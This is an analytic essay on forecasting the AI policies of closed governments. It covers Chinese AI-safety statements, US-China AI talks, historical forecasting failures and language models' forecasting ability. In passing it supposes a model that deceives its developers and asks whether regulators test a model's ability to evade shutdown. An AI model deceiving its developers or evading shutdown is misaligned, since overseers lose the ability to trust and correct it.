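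Events soon favoured the second view. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic, an American AI company, take its two most powerful models off the market. The Brennan Center (2026) called it a "chaotic" ban on foreigners' use of Claude Fable 5, the publicly available one of the two. Outsiders could not tell whether the government had singled out Anthropic or adopted a new policy. Two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed leaks that it would release GPT-5.6 only to a limited group of organisations that the government had vetted, as Stratfor reported. On the same day Anthropic said it could release Mythos 5, the other withdrawn model, to a small set of approved users. The technology journalist Timothy B. Lee concluded in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) that the government had adopted a new policy.

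The restriction on Anthropic was weak evidence of a general policy, because a dispute with the company would have explained it equally well. A similar restriction on OpenAI, a competitor, was much harder to explain that way. But OpenAI had agreed to a request, and it said publicly that it did not think such a process should become the long-term default. Neither forecast had defined "licensing" in advance, so whether this counts depends on the definition used.

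The administration reportedly finished the testing framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* had already described a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. Forecasters therefore have to infer policy from companies' behavior, much as they do in China. They can record the time between each new model's announcement and its general release, and who may use it in the meantime.

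Unpublished orders to American companies are easier to detect because the companies can confirm an instruction and complain about it. OpenAI confirmed the leaks about GPT-5.6 within about a day. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent did not respond when Reuters asked about their H200 approvals in January, and Nvidia took until August to report a first shipment.

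## Statements on AI risk made to foreign audiences

The Chinese government did not publish its orders on Nvidia's chips, but it publishes most of what its leaders tell foreigners about the dangers of AI. They have said for years that countries should manage these dangers together. If they mean it, the United States and China might one day agree to limit their most powerful systems, but a government that wrongly trusted them could hold back its own companies and get nothing in return. A forecaster therefore needs to know how much these statements should raise the probability that China will accept limits.

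### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker can make or abandon without penalty. A government that wants joint limits on AI will call for them, but so will one that only wants to look responsible or slow a rival down. The likelihood ratio of such a statement is therefore often close to 1.

Costly signals are harder to fake. The political scientist James Fearon described two kinds in 1997. A government can sink costs by spending money or effort in advance, or tie its hands by arranging to face consequences if it backs out later. Chinese leaders have no voters to punish a broken promise, but they tie their hands somewhat when they put a promise into a domestic plan, because officials then build budgets and careers around it.

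The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can carry information when the speaker's interests partly match the listener's. Washington and Beijing both want to avoid mistaking an AI accident for an attack, so neither gains by misleading the other about whom to call. They have more reason to mislead each other about restraint, since each would benefit if only the other held back.

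| Date | Statement or act | Cost to Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Foreign Ministry proposes a UN body to govern AI | None |
| November 2024 | Xi agrees with President Biden that humans must control nuclear weapons | Low; outsiders cannot check it |
| February 2025 | Launch of a Chinese counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes | Low |
| March 2026 | Five-Year Plan covers AI risk management | Moderate; officials must act on it |
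| July 2026 | Xi warns of loss of control over AI | Low |
| September 2026 | Third AI Safety Governance Framework | Low; it binds nobody |
| September 2026 | AI dialogue and incident channel with Washington | Low until there is an incident to report |
| November 2026 | Ratification of the World AI Cooperation Organization | Moderate, but it limits no Chinese model |

Repeating a statement that commits a government to nothing doesn't make it much stronger evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst gives a 3 percent chance that Beijing will accept a binding limit on its most advanced models by the end of 2028. If a government that will accept such a limit is 1.2 times as likely to make a statement about shared risk as one that won't, one statement raises the forecast to 3.6 percent. Treating 12 such statements as independent would multiply the odds by 1.2¹², or about 8.9, and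 raise the forecast to 22 percent. But officials who have settled on a line will keep repeating it, so the later statements add almost no evidence.

### What Beijing means by "safety"

The most hopeful collection of these statements is *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (July 2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI. The collection argues that China has signalled a willingness to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017. Seven of its 12 entries are statements that Chinese leaders or diplomats made or signed. Four others concern Chinese scholars, and three of those feature the same scientist, Yi Zeng. In one, Zeng told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction.

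The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) presents itself as China's version of the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) studied it in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. The British and American institutes test AI models, but CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad. It is a network of existing bodies, centred on Tsinghua University in Beijing. Singer and colleagues believe that its leading experts are genuinely worried about catastrophic risks, but that the government backs it mostly to take part in global discussions.

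In July 2024 the Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety, and many observers expected a Chinese institute that would test advanced models. They were right that a new body would appear but wrong about its role. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, by the same researchers, describes CnAISDA as "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system". At that time, it had no dedicated staff, no budget and no Chinese-language website.

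China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, argued in 2025 that Western readers were misunderstanding the word "safety." The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, including the Party's security. A Chinese standard that took effect in November 2025 requires AI developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated monthly, covering 31 risks. The list of risks begins with violations of "core socialist values." Sample questions sold as a supplement to the standard treat support for Uyghur culture as a threat to national unity. When the project's researchers asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, two named none.

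The dispute matters because some companies appear on both sides of it. In December 2024, 17 Chinese AI companies signed a safety pledge that resembled an international one, which some Western researchers took as a sign of agreement. Ten of the 17 also helped with the *anquan* standard. They may well have been sincere both times, but a promise to test for "safety" doesn't specify which risks it covers. AI Frontiers adds that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the international pledge had fulfilled it, although compliance was patchy in other countries too.

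Some Chinese statements on AI safety can be about censorship and others about loss of control. The Chinese standard mostly concerns what chatbots say, and a company could pass it with a model that deceives its developers. Xi's warnings about loss of control are hard to read as being about censorship. A forecaster can avoid the ambiguity by naming the risk in the question. "Will China require safety tests?" resolved yes years ago, but MIRI's 12 entries include no rule that would lead to a yes on "Will the CAC require developers to test whether a model can evade shutdown?"

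### From the Five-Year Plan to a new world body

China published its 15th Five-Year Plan, covering 2026 to 2030, in March 2026. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), published in AI Safety in China by the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, counted 30 mentions of AI in the plan. Its headline called this the first plan to include AI safety, though the article notes a brief reference in the previous one. The new plan tells officials to manage risks throughout a model's life using monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The only examples of risk it names are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. Concordia AI found no significant change on cooperation with other countries.

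On 17 July Xi spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which he had never attended before. He called for measures "to forestall loss of control" and for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". Xi had used similar language about monitoring and emergencies at a Politburo study session in April 2025, and the Five-Year Plan repeated it 11 months later. That part of the speech is fairly credible because Xi had given the policy to his own officials before he presented it to foreigners. The warning about loss of control went further than the examples in the plan.

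Not all Chinese experts had ranked that risk highly. AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank had acknowledged the danger of losing control of very advanced AI but made it a medium-to-low priority, because it thought this unlikely in the near term. By 10 September 2026, AI Safety in China had reported that China's AI regulator had flagged both loss of control and the biological risks of AI. The regulator's warning is better evidence of change than the Shanghai speech, because regulators address companies that have to listen to them.

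Later that month the standards committee TC260 released the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. An annual schedule is the simpler explanation for the timing, since the committee also published the first two versions in September, in 2024 and 2025. Concordia AI presented the release as a clue to what Xi might want from his meeting with Trump, but the content of successive versions is a better guide than the date. The Carnegie Endowment noted that the second version warned about criminals misusing open models but proposed little more than better assessment of the models' flaws. A forecaster could check whether the third version has the same gap between the risks it describes and the remedies it proposes.

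The NPCSC's ratification of the World AI Cooperation Organization on 6 November looks like the strongest commitment of the year because it involved a treaty and a vote. Premier Li Qiang had announced the government's support for the organisation, provisionally based in Shanghai, in July 2025. Xi promoted it again that autumn, but AI Safety in China still found the details sparse. Ratification, 15 months after Li's announcement, showed that Beijing was serious about founding the body.

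China's proposal to found an international AI organisation is weak evidence of whether it will limit AI. AI Frontiers described the proposal as part of a Chinese diplomacy increasingly focused on spreading AI to other countries, with the safety of the most advanced models a secondary concern. A government that wanted influence over the rules for AI would found such an organisation whether or not it planned to restrain its own companies.

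### Before the September summit

Xi's state visit to Washington, from 23 to 25 September 2026, tested these readings. The two governments had held one official dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, six months after Xi and Biden agreed to it. That autumn AI Safety in China reported that both sides had indicated a second round was likely, but none followed for two years. A forecaster who gave a 75 percent chance of a second round within a year would have had a Brier score of 0.56.

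In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to restart AI talks, and their officials met about four months later. By then, two of three promises of AI talks had led to a meeting. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, puts the chance that the next promise leads to a meeting at 3/5, or 60 percent. That is higher than a complete sceptic would expect but lower than the official statements suggested.

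A former American official interviewed for ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* recalled that Beijing was at first unreceptive to Biden's proposals, but changed its mind partly because it saw "little downside" in talking. If so, outsiders should not have read much into its agreement to talk.

Most predictions made before the summit are hard to score. AI Safety in China wrote in May that the dialogue "could pave the way for more substantive breakthroughs". McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, predicted that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith on AI safety, but named no act that would reveal bad faith. Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, warned that serious talks might not proceed, because unrelated disputes had derailed earlier efforts. The headline of the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) continued "Don't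 count them out either", which covers both outcomes.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, came closest to describing the result. They recommended a modest exchange of technical practices instead of a deal modelled on arms control. Although this was advice rather than a forecast, it shows that outsiders were considering the likely outcome two months in advance.

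### What the two governments announced

The summit produced a plan for an AI dialogue in November and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but no binding limits. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report, found no major breakthroughs and described China's one-page statement as light on details. Officials had already held a first round of the dialogue in New York days before the summit, so anyone who counted each announcement as new progress would have counted the same dialogue twice.

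Comparing the two governments' accounts, or readouts, shows which points both were willing to publish.

| Subject | Chinese account | American account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Dialogue on artificial intelligence | "Super Intelligence Dialogue" |
| Next meeting | "Next round" in November | Will meet by November |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Guard against shared risks; compare ways of testing models before release |
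| Incidents | A communication channel for AI-related incidents | A direct channel for warnings of serious incidents |
| Human control, November | Both countries should keep AI under human control | Leaders agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI |

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Xinhua used "artificial intelligence" in its summit report. In November it used "super intelligence" only in summarizing Trump's remarks, and Xi still spoke of AI. Either Beijing never agreed to the change or it agreed and ignored it. In both cases, an outsider with only the American text would have wrongly expected Beijing to adopt the new term.

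The incident channel is the most reliable result because it appears in both accounts. Crawford and Sobel's argument also gives a reason to believe this kind of promise, since both sides lose if a warning fails to arrive. The channel will become a costly signal only when one government uses it to admit a serious failure in its own country.

The lack of binding limits is poor evidence of what Beijing wanted, because Washington did not want them. ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead. The summit would probably have ended the same way even if Xi had privately been willing to accept limits, so the result doesn't show whether MIRI or the sceptics understood him better. A forecast of joint limits needs a separate probability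 for each government, since the more open government can be the obstacle.

### The missing November round

Bessent told an audience in New York on 10 November that the United States and China had begun the work by setting up the dialogue. He expected them to exchange practices for testing advanced models and for keeping human judgment in command. The same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the talks were "at a technical level" and that there was nothing to announce, according to Prokerala's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

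Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi proposed closer coordination against the security risks of AI, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which does not mention a dialogue round. Trump rejected global regulation of AI the same day, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

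Bessent announced the understanding on military AI in an interview the day after the meeting, which AsiaOne covered in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The understanding covers more decisions than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but the 2024 statement appeared in both governments' accounts. Xinhua's report of the Shenzhen meeting has only a general sentence from Xi about human control. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

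It is therefore unclear whether the November round took place. It probably did if technical conversations or a discussion between the leaders count, but the public statements of November do not establish that there was a separate meeting confirmed by both governments. A forecasting question about the round would have needed a definition of "round" in advance.

A question about binding limits is easier to resolve. AI came up at six meetings between Chinese and American presidents from November 2023 to November 2026, and none produced a binding limit on either country's models. The same adjustment as for the promised talks gives a probability of 1/8, or about 13 percent, that the next meeting will produce one. That is probably too high while Trump opposes new guardrails.

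### A test ban and a climate pledge

Chinese leaders have sometimes followed vague promises with real commitments. On 5 October 1993, China tested a nuclear weapon while the other four declared nuclear powers had paused their own tests. The same day, Beijing promised to help conclude a treaty by 1996 that would ban all tests, and to stop testing once the treaty took effect. China then carried out six more tests in less than three years, which made the promise look empty.

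A government that planned to sign the treaty but wanted to finish its testing first would also have held these tests. France did much the same, resuming tests in 1995 and signing the following year. The signals that could distinguish the two explanations came in June 1996, when China's negotiators in Geneva gave up their demand for a permanent exemption for "peaceful" nuclear explosions and Beijing announced that it would hold only one more test. It held that test on 29 July, began a moratorium the next day and signed the treaty on 24 September, the day it opened for signature.

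Diplomats in Geneva were the first to see China's concession on peaceful nuclear explosions, but anyone could read the announcement about its last test, and foreign seismologists could check that the explosions had stopped. China's 1993 promise was more informative than it looked because it named an act and a year, whereas Xi's statements on AI have named neither. Signing the test-ban treaty was a limited signal, since by 2025 neither China nor the United States had ratified it.

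Outsiders had less warning of the climate pledge. On 22 September 2020 Xi told the UN General Assembly that China would reach carbon neutrality before 2060, a goal that few foreign observers had predicted. European leaders had pressed him for such a target eight days earlier, so they knew the question was open. The best evidence was the work of a Tsinghua University group led by China's former climate negotiator Xie Zhenhua. The group had been studying how the country could make deep cuts in emissions, but it published its main results only in October, after the speech.

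This precedent is a reason to follow CnAISDA even though it has little power. It is also based at Tsinghua, and one of its leaders, Xue Lan, advises the State Council. A detailed study by its members of how China could limit advanced AI would be a more specific signal than another speech about shared risks. Such a study would still be weak evidence on its own, because advisers study many policies that governments never adopt.

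Xi risked little by giving his climate speech, but domestic documents later made its commitments harder to abandon. In October 2021 the State Council issued an action plan that gave ministries and provinces tasks for making emissions peak before 2030. Local governments nevertheless approved many new coal power stations in the following years. A comparable step for AI would be a plan that assigned an agency to prevent loss of control and set a deadline. The Five-Year Plan has instructions on monitoring and emergencies, but nothing that specific on loss of control.

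Both precedents were chosen because a commitment followed, so they cannot supply a base rate. Beijing refused American requests to join nuclear arms talks in 2019 and 2020. In July 2024 it suspended arms control consultations with Washington because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. The AI dialogue could stop for a similar reason, since the two governments still disagreed about AI chips and export controls after the Shenzhen meeting (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

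## How accurate forecasts about closed states have been

Hardly anyone who predicted the outcome of the AI talks between Washington and Beijing gave a probability, so nobody can score those predictions. Since the 1980s, researchers have scored several large sets of forecasts on other political subjects, but none of those studies reports a separate score for closed states. Tests limited to closed governments, such as George's check of inferences drawn from wartime propaganda and Lee's ranking of nine Politburo members, are much smaller.

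### Experts, volunteers and intelligence analysts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the first big study of expert political forecasts over about two decades from the mid-1980s. His 284 participants commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. According to Collins's *Expert Political judgment*, Tetlock typically offered three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and participants rated how likely each was from 0 to 10. On average, the experts did about as well as someone who gave each outcome the same chance. They did better than undergraduates but worse than simple statistical models. Tetlock later said in 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes* that using the study as a reason to ignore experts was a "somewhat dangerous misreading".

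A small part of Tetlock's data concerns what governments hide. In 1988 and 1997 he asked which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change, and he and his colleagues could not score the longest-range answers until 2022. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Weapons programmes are usually secret, so this is a modest sign that expertise helps with forecasting closed decisions. The specialists' advantage may also have come from technical knowledge, such as which countries could build a bomb.

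In 2011 IARPA, the American intelligence services' research agency, started a forecasting tournament between university teams. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with Barbara Mellers, won it using volunteers. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) covers the first two years and finds that skill was surprisingly consistent. The better forecasters scored higher on tests of reasoning and political knowledge and were more open-minded. Training in probability and working in teams also helped. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, performance in one year correlated at 0.65 with performance in the next, which is too high to be explained by luck. The project called its top 2 percent of forecasters "superforecasters".

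Professional analysts in a Canadian study did better than Tetlock's experts. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored forecasts by 15 government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa from 2005 to 2011. The analysts attached a number to each forecast in internal drafts, and outside experts later judged what had happened. Many governments in the region were closed, but Mandel and Barnes did not score forecasts about them separately. The analysts were underconfident, and their 75 percent forecasts would have been more accurate at 90 percent. Mandel and Barnes suggest that the analysts were careful because they had to defend their forecasts to managers, whereas Tetlock's participants were anonymous.

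American researchers later tested intelligence reports that expressed probabilities in words instead of numbers. They took 41 well-regarded reports from 2012 to 2014, turned their statements into 99 questions, and asked experienced analysts what probabilities the reports implied. They put the same questions to an internal prediction market where intelligence agency employees traded points on the outcomes. The market was clearly more accurate. Newer information explained at most part of its advantage, since readers who took account of current events reduced their error only from 0.416 to 0.394.

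| Forecasters | Number of forecasts | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetlock's experts | 82,361 | The best explained about 20% of the variation in outcomes | The Canadian analysts explained 76% |
| Good Judgment Project, first two years | Over 150,000 by 743 people, on 199 events | Skill lasted from year to year | – |
| Canadian analysts | 1,514 | Brier score of 0.074 | 0.240 for always giving the base rate |
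| American intelligence reports | 99 questions | Average error of 0.416 | 0.302 for the prediction market; 0.5 for always saying 50% |

The average error in the last row is the absolute difference between the probability and the outcome, so it cannot be compared with a Brier score. The American test also scored readers' interpretations, which may differ from what the reports' writers believed. On 22 of the 83 questions that at least two people answered, readers' estimates from the same report differed by 50 percentage points or more, so those reports barely amounted to forecasts.

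### The trouble with easy questions

Forecasters can get most answers right without much skill if most questions are easy. Many questions may be easy because analysts partly choose what to forecast and governments often want to know about unlikely disasters. For example, one of the Canadian forecasts gave a 10 percent chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months, and most newspaper readers would have said something similar.

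The Canadian score of 0.074 is much better than 0.240, the score for giving every event the overall base rate, but a gap that large is possible even when the questions are easy. Suppose that 60 of 100 forecasts concern whether something will continue, 40 concern whether something new will happen, and things stay as they are 95 percent of the time. The forecast event then happens in 59 cases (57 continuations and two changes), so always forecasting 59 percent scores 0.59 × 0.41, or about 0.24. Someone who knows nothing about the countries but always puts 95 percent on no change scores 0.0475, better than the Canadian analysts.

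The real questions were probably harder than these invented ones. Mandel and Barnes found that the analysts still separated events from non-events well on forecasts that experts rated as harder (an AUC of 0.913, against 0.966 for the easier ones). A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts and found no support for the idea that easy topics explained most of the skill, partly because the most important judgments scored as well as the rest. Even so, a rule of "no change" would be a better baseline than the overall base rate, particularly for a one-party state where most policies continue from one month to the next.

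Unclear questions cause a second kind of selection. Mandel and Barnes left out about 20 percent of the numerical forecasts because nobody could say for certain whether the event had happened. Counting these as partly right or unknown worsened the Brier score to 0.090, which is still good. Such cases are probably more common with closed governments, since outsiders may never learn what an agency decided.

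Tournament organisers also choose questions that they can settle easily. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* criticises IARPA's tournaments for this, arguing that they sacrificed policy relevance for clear answers. An organiser can settle a question about an election or an exchange rate in a day, but it is much harder to write a question with a clear answer about whether Beijing is becoming stricter with AI companies.

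Unlike a forecaster who always bets on no change, the American reports overestimated the chance of change. They implied a 20 to 40 percent chance for 29 events, of which one happened, and a 60 to 80 percent chance for 24 events, of which eight happened. Analysts write reports about possible trouble, so their readers may expect more change than will happen. An outsider who reads mainly specialist newsletters on Chinese AI rules runs the same risk.

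### The end of zero-COVID

Policy reversals are the hardest events to predict for forecasters who assume no change. From 2020, China tried to stop every COVID-19 outbreak with mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns, then abandoned the policy within a few weeks in December 2022. Official signals that autumn had been mixed.

| Date (2022) | Signal | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 10–12 October | People's Daily defends the policy in three commentaries on successive days | Keep |
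| 16 October | Xi reaffirms it at the Party congress | Keep |
| 5 November | Health officials promise to hold to it "unswervingly" | Keep |
| 11 November | The government issues 20 measures that shorten quarantine and stop the tracing of contacts' contacts | Loosen |
| 30 November | Vice Premier Sun Chunlan speaks of a "new situation" and leaves out the usual phrase "dynamic zero-COVID" | Abandon |
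| 7 December | Ten further measures end most lockdowns and mass testing | Policy dropped |

Anyone who ranked these texts by authority would have expected the zero-COVID policy to last, because Xi's speech outranked the others. The 20 measures were the first solid evidence of change, though officials presented them as an improvement to the policy. Sun's omission was a good signal of the kind that readers of the party press look for, but it came only a week before the government abandoned the policy. By then, protests had spread to several cities after a deadly apartment fire in Ürümqi on 24 November.

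Goldman Sachs left the best record of dated forecasts. In September its economists thought China was unlikely to start reopening before the second quarter of 2023, according to Al Arabiya's *Goldman cuts China's growth forecast for 2023 as COVID-zero policy remains* (2022). Early in November, Bloomberg's *China Stocks May Rally 20% on a Full Reopening, Goldman Says* reported that the bank saw signs of preparation but still expected the rules to loosen in the second quarter. Goldman Sachs' *China 2023 Outlook* (2022) assumed that reopening would begin shortly after the legislature's annual meeting in March. On 27 November, with protests under way, the bank gave a 30 percent chance of reopening before April, the same as earlier that month, although that estimate now included some chance of a "forced and disorderly exit" (Fortune (2022)). It gave a chance of about 60 percent for the second quarter.

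ForexLive (2022) noted that reopening before April was earlier than most people expected, so other banks would probably have scored worse. Economists in a November Bloomberg survey also picked a period for the start of reopening, but they were not asked what the first steps would be (Taipei Times, 2022). An economist who counted the 20 measures as a start could have forecast an early reopening and been right by that definition.

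In *When will China end Covid Zero?*, Barnett (2022) asked users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, to predict the date. Their median was 1 July 2023, which amounts to a 50 percent chance that the policy would end by then. The question resolved to 26 December 2022, the day the government announced that it would drop quarantine for arrivals, so the median was 187 days late. A successor question, *When will China end Zero-COVID?* (Beck, 2022), opened on 1 December and had a median of 25 January 2023, which was 30 days late. The second median was far closer, but much of the evidence was public by then.

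| Forecast | Probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, 27 November: reopening before April 2023 | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Metaculus, question closing 1 December: zero-COVID over by 1 July 2023 | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| Good Judgment Open, final forecast: no quarantine for arrivals before July 2023 | 95% | Yes | 0.002 |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative, final forecast: an announced end by 31 December | 4% | No | 0.002 |

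Goldman's score is worse than the Metaculus one because its deadline was three months earlier. The bank put about 90 percent on reopening by the end of June, which would have scored 0.01. The last two scores are poor measures of foresight. Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 July 2023, will the People's Republic of China (PRC) cease* (2022) closed on 7 January 2023, more than a week after Beijing had announced the change, so the final forecasters could get the answer from the news. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will China announce an end to its zero Covid policy* (2022) resolved as "did not happen" although the controls had gone, because it required official statements from national Party officials and the Party never announced that it had ended the policy. The crowd's 4 percent was a good reading of the rules, but a 4 percent forecast that the policy would end in practice would have scored 0.92.

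Questions that depend on a closed government's own data carry a similar risk. Good Judgment Open's *Between 20 May 2022 and 31 December 2022, will the 7-day rolling* (2022) asked whether China's average daily cases would reach 100,000. The official count never came near that level, and the health commission stopped publishing daily figures on 25 December. A leaked internal estimate put infections at 248 million in the first 20 days of December.

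Few China specialists published dated probabilities that autumn, so their record is harder to judge. MacroPolo, a think tank on China's economy, admitted in *Point of No Return* (13 December 2022) that its analysts had underestimated how far Beijing would change course.

The banks seem to have gone wrong by assuming that Beijing would prepare before it acted. By late November, Goldman thought the leadership had clearly signalled its aim to leave zero-COVID, but it expected no reopening until April because medical and public preparations would take time, according to investingLive. As of that month, only about 40 percent of people over 80 had received a booster, which would have been a strong argument for waiting if the government had controlled the timing. Record case numbers, empty local budgets and the protests all made waiting harder, and outsiders still can't say how much each contributed.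 Goldman was right about the direction of policy but wrong about the date. It didn't change its odds during the protests, which suggests it gave them too little weight.

### Missiles in Cuba and the fall of the Soviet Union

American analysts made a different mistake in 1962, when they relied on the Soviet Union's past behaviour. In a special national intelligence estimate dated 19 September, they recognised that putting nuclear missiles in Cuba would give the Soviet Union a military advantage, but concluded that doing so would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date". The first missiles had reached the island more than a week earlier, and an American spy plane photographed the sites on 14 October.

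The analysts' reasoning was sensible given what they knew. They believed the Soviet Union had never stationed nuclear missiles outside its own territory, but it had secretly kept some in East Germany for several months in 1959, which historians confirmed only decades later. A base rate for a closed government includes only the acts outsiders have noticed, so it tends to be too low for secret ones.

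John McCone, the CIA's director, suspected in August that Moscow was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. He reasoned that it would not have sent advanced anti-aircraft missiles there unless it had something to hide from American planes. He was right, but the inference was less secure than it looks now, because the anti-aircraft missiles could also have protected Cuba from an ordinary invasion. Soviet officials assured Washington in public and in private that they had no need of nuclear missile bases there. Sherman Kent, whose office wrote the estimate, later argued that Khrushchev had blundered and that no analyst could be expected to foresee a blunder. This defence has some force, because Khrushchev had to withdraw the missiles within weeks, but it would also excuse almost any failure to foresee a surprise.

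Secrecy had less to do with the failure to predict the Soviet collapse. By 1990 the country was more open than it had been for decades, and Lithuania had publicly declared independence. No leader decided to dissolve the union until the last weeks of 1991, so methods for detecting hidden decisions could not have predicted the collapse in 1988, even if they had revealed Moscow's intentions perfectly.

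In 1988 Tetlock asked experts about the future of the Soviet Union, among other subjects. Experts who said they were 80 percent confident were right only about half the time. One explanation is that predicting the Soviet collapse required believing both that Mikhail Gorbachev sincerely wanted reform and that the system was too weak to survive it, and few experts believed both. Liberals were more likely to believe the first and conservatives the second.

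The CIA's analysts did grow pessimistic about the Soviet Union. A national intelligence estimate of November 1990 put the odds for the following year at roughly even for further decline short of anarchy, and at about one in five or less each for anarchy, military intervention and the start of a recovery. These odds were unusually explicit for the time, but none of the four scenarios closely matches what happened in 1991, when a coup failed in August and the union dissolved peacefully in December. The dissident Andrei Amalrik had come closer to the outcome in a 1970 essay that asked whether the Soviet Union would survive until 1984, though he expected a war with China to destroy it and his date was seven years too early.

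### Language models and leaked answers

Language models now forecast ordinary questions about as well as the best people. In October 2025, Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* still had superforecasters ahead of every model on ForecastBench, the institute's running test. The superforecasters' Brier score, adjusted for question difficulty, was 0.081, compared with 0.101 for the best model. By July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

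Metaculus, which sets a team of its best human forecasters against a team of the best bots, found the same trend. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots' average score per question relative to the humans was −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. Zero would mean a tie, and the last gap is far too small to count as a human lead. De Neufville, who had doubted the machines a year earlier, noted in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that bots held three of the top five places in Metaculus's summer cup on 20 August.

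These tests avoid the biggest flaw in earlier ones, which is leaked answers. A model asked about a past event may have been trained on text that gives the result, or may find it through a search meant to return only older pages. Telling the model to ignore the result does not work. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) cites an experiment that found a 52 percent gap in Brier scores between simulated and real ignorance. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) treats such leaks as a persistent problem in tests on geopolitical events. The surest control is to ask only about events that haven't happened yet, as ForecastBench and Metaculus do.

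Live tests allow another kind of leak, because a model can copy other people's forecasts. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that when GPT-4.5 was given market prices, its forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with them. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the dispute, but the ForecastBench team itself reported the copying. The human forecasts in the comparison date from 2024, and *The copier line* counts only 57 resolved market questions behind them. The institute acknowledged that its extrapolation grows less reliable with time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

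None of this shows how well the models would forecast closed states. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from data series such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed clashes, whose long records give a model a ready base rate. Chinese AI rules have no such series. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI equals top humans on traditional questions but asks how far that success extends to other kinds, such as how one event would change the chance of another. Forecasts that depend on who runs the CAC require this kind of judgment. Models may also respond poorly to new evidence. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* describes earlier research in which they revised their forecasts too little and inconsistently, much as Goldman did during the protests.

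### The missing questions on Chinese AI policy

Public platforms have resolved hardly any questions about Chinese AI policy, so neither people nor machines have a track record on it. The closest thing to one is the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will China implement new national-level measures that regulate AI development* (2025). The question, which opened on 1 May 2025, was whether binding new national measures on AI would take effect by the end of the year. Its public page listed it as suspended, with no probability or outcome.

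It was also a weak test of foresight. The CAC and its partners had adopted the labelling rules in March, to take effect on 1 September, so a forecaster who knew this could have answered yes on the day the question opened. The remaining doubt was whether White & Case, the law firm whose tracker decided the answer, would list the rules as the question required.

A companion question about the United States, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates*, was scored. The crowd's final forecast gave a 1 percent chance that a federal law regulating AI would pass before 2026, and none did. The Brier score was 0.0001, but Congress had not passed such a law before, and the forecast covered only eight months.

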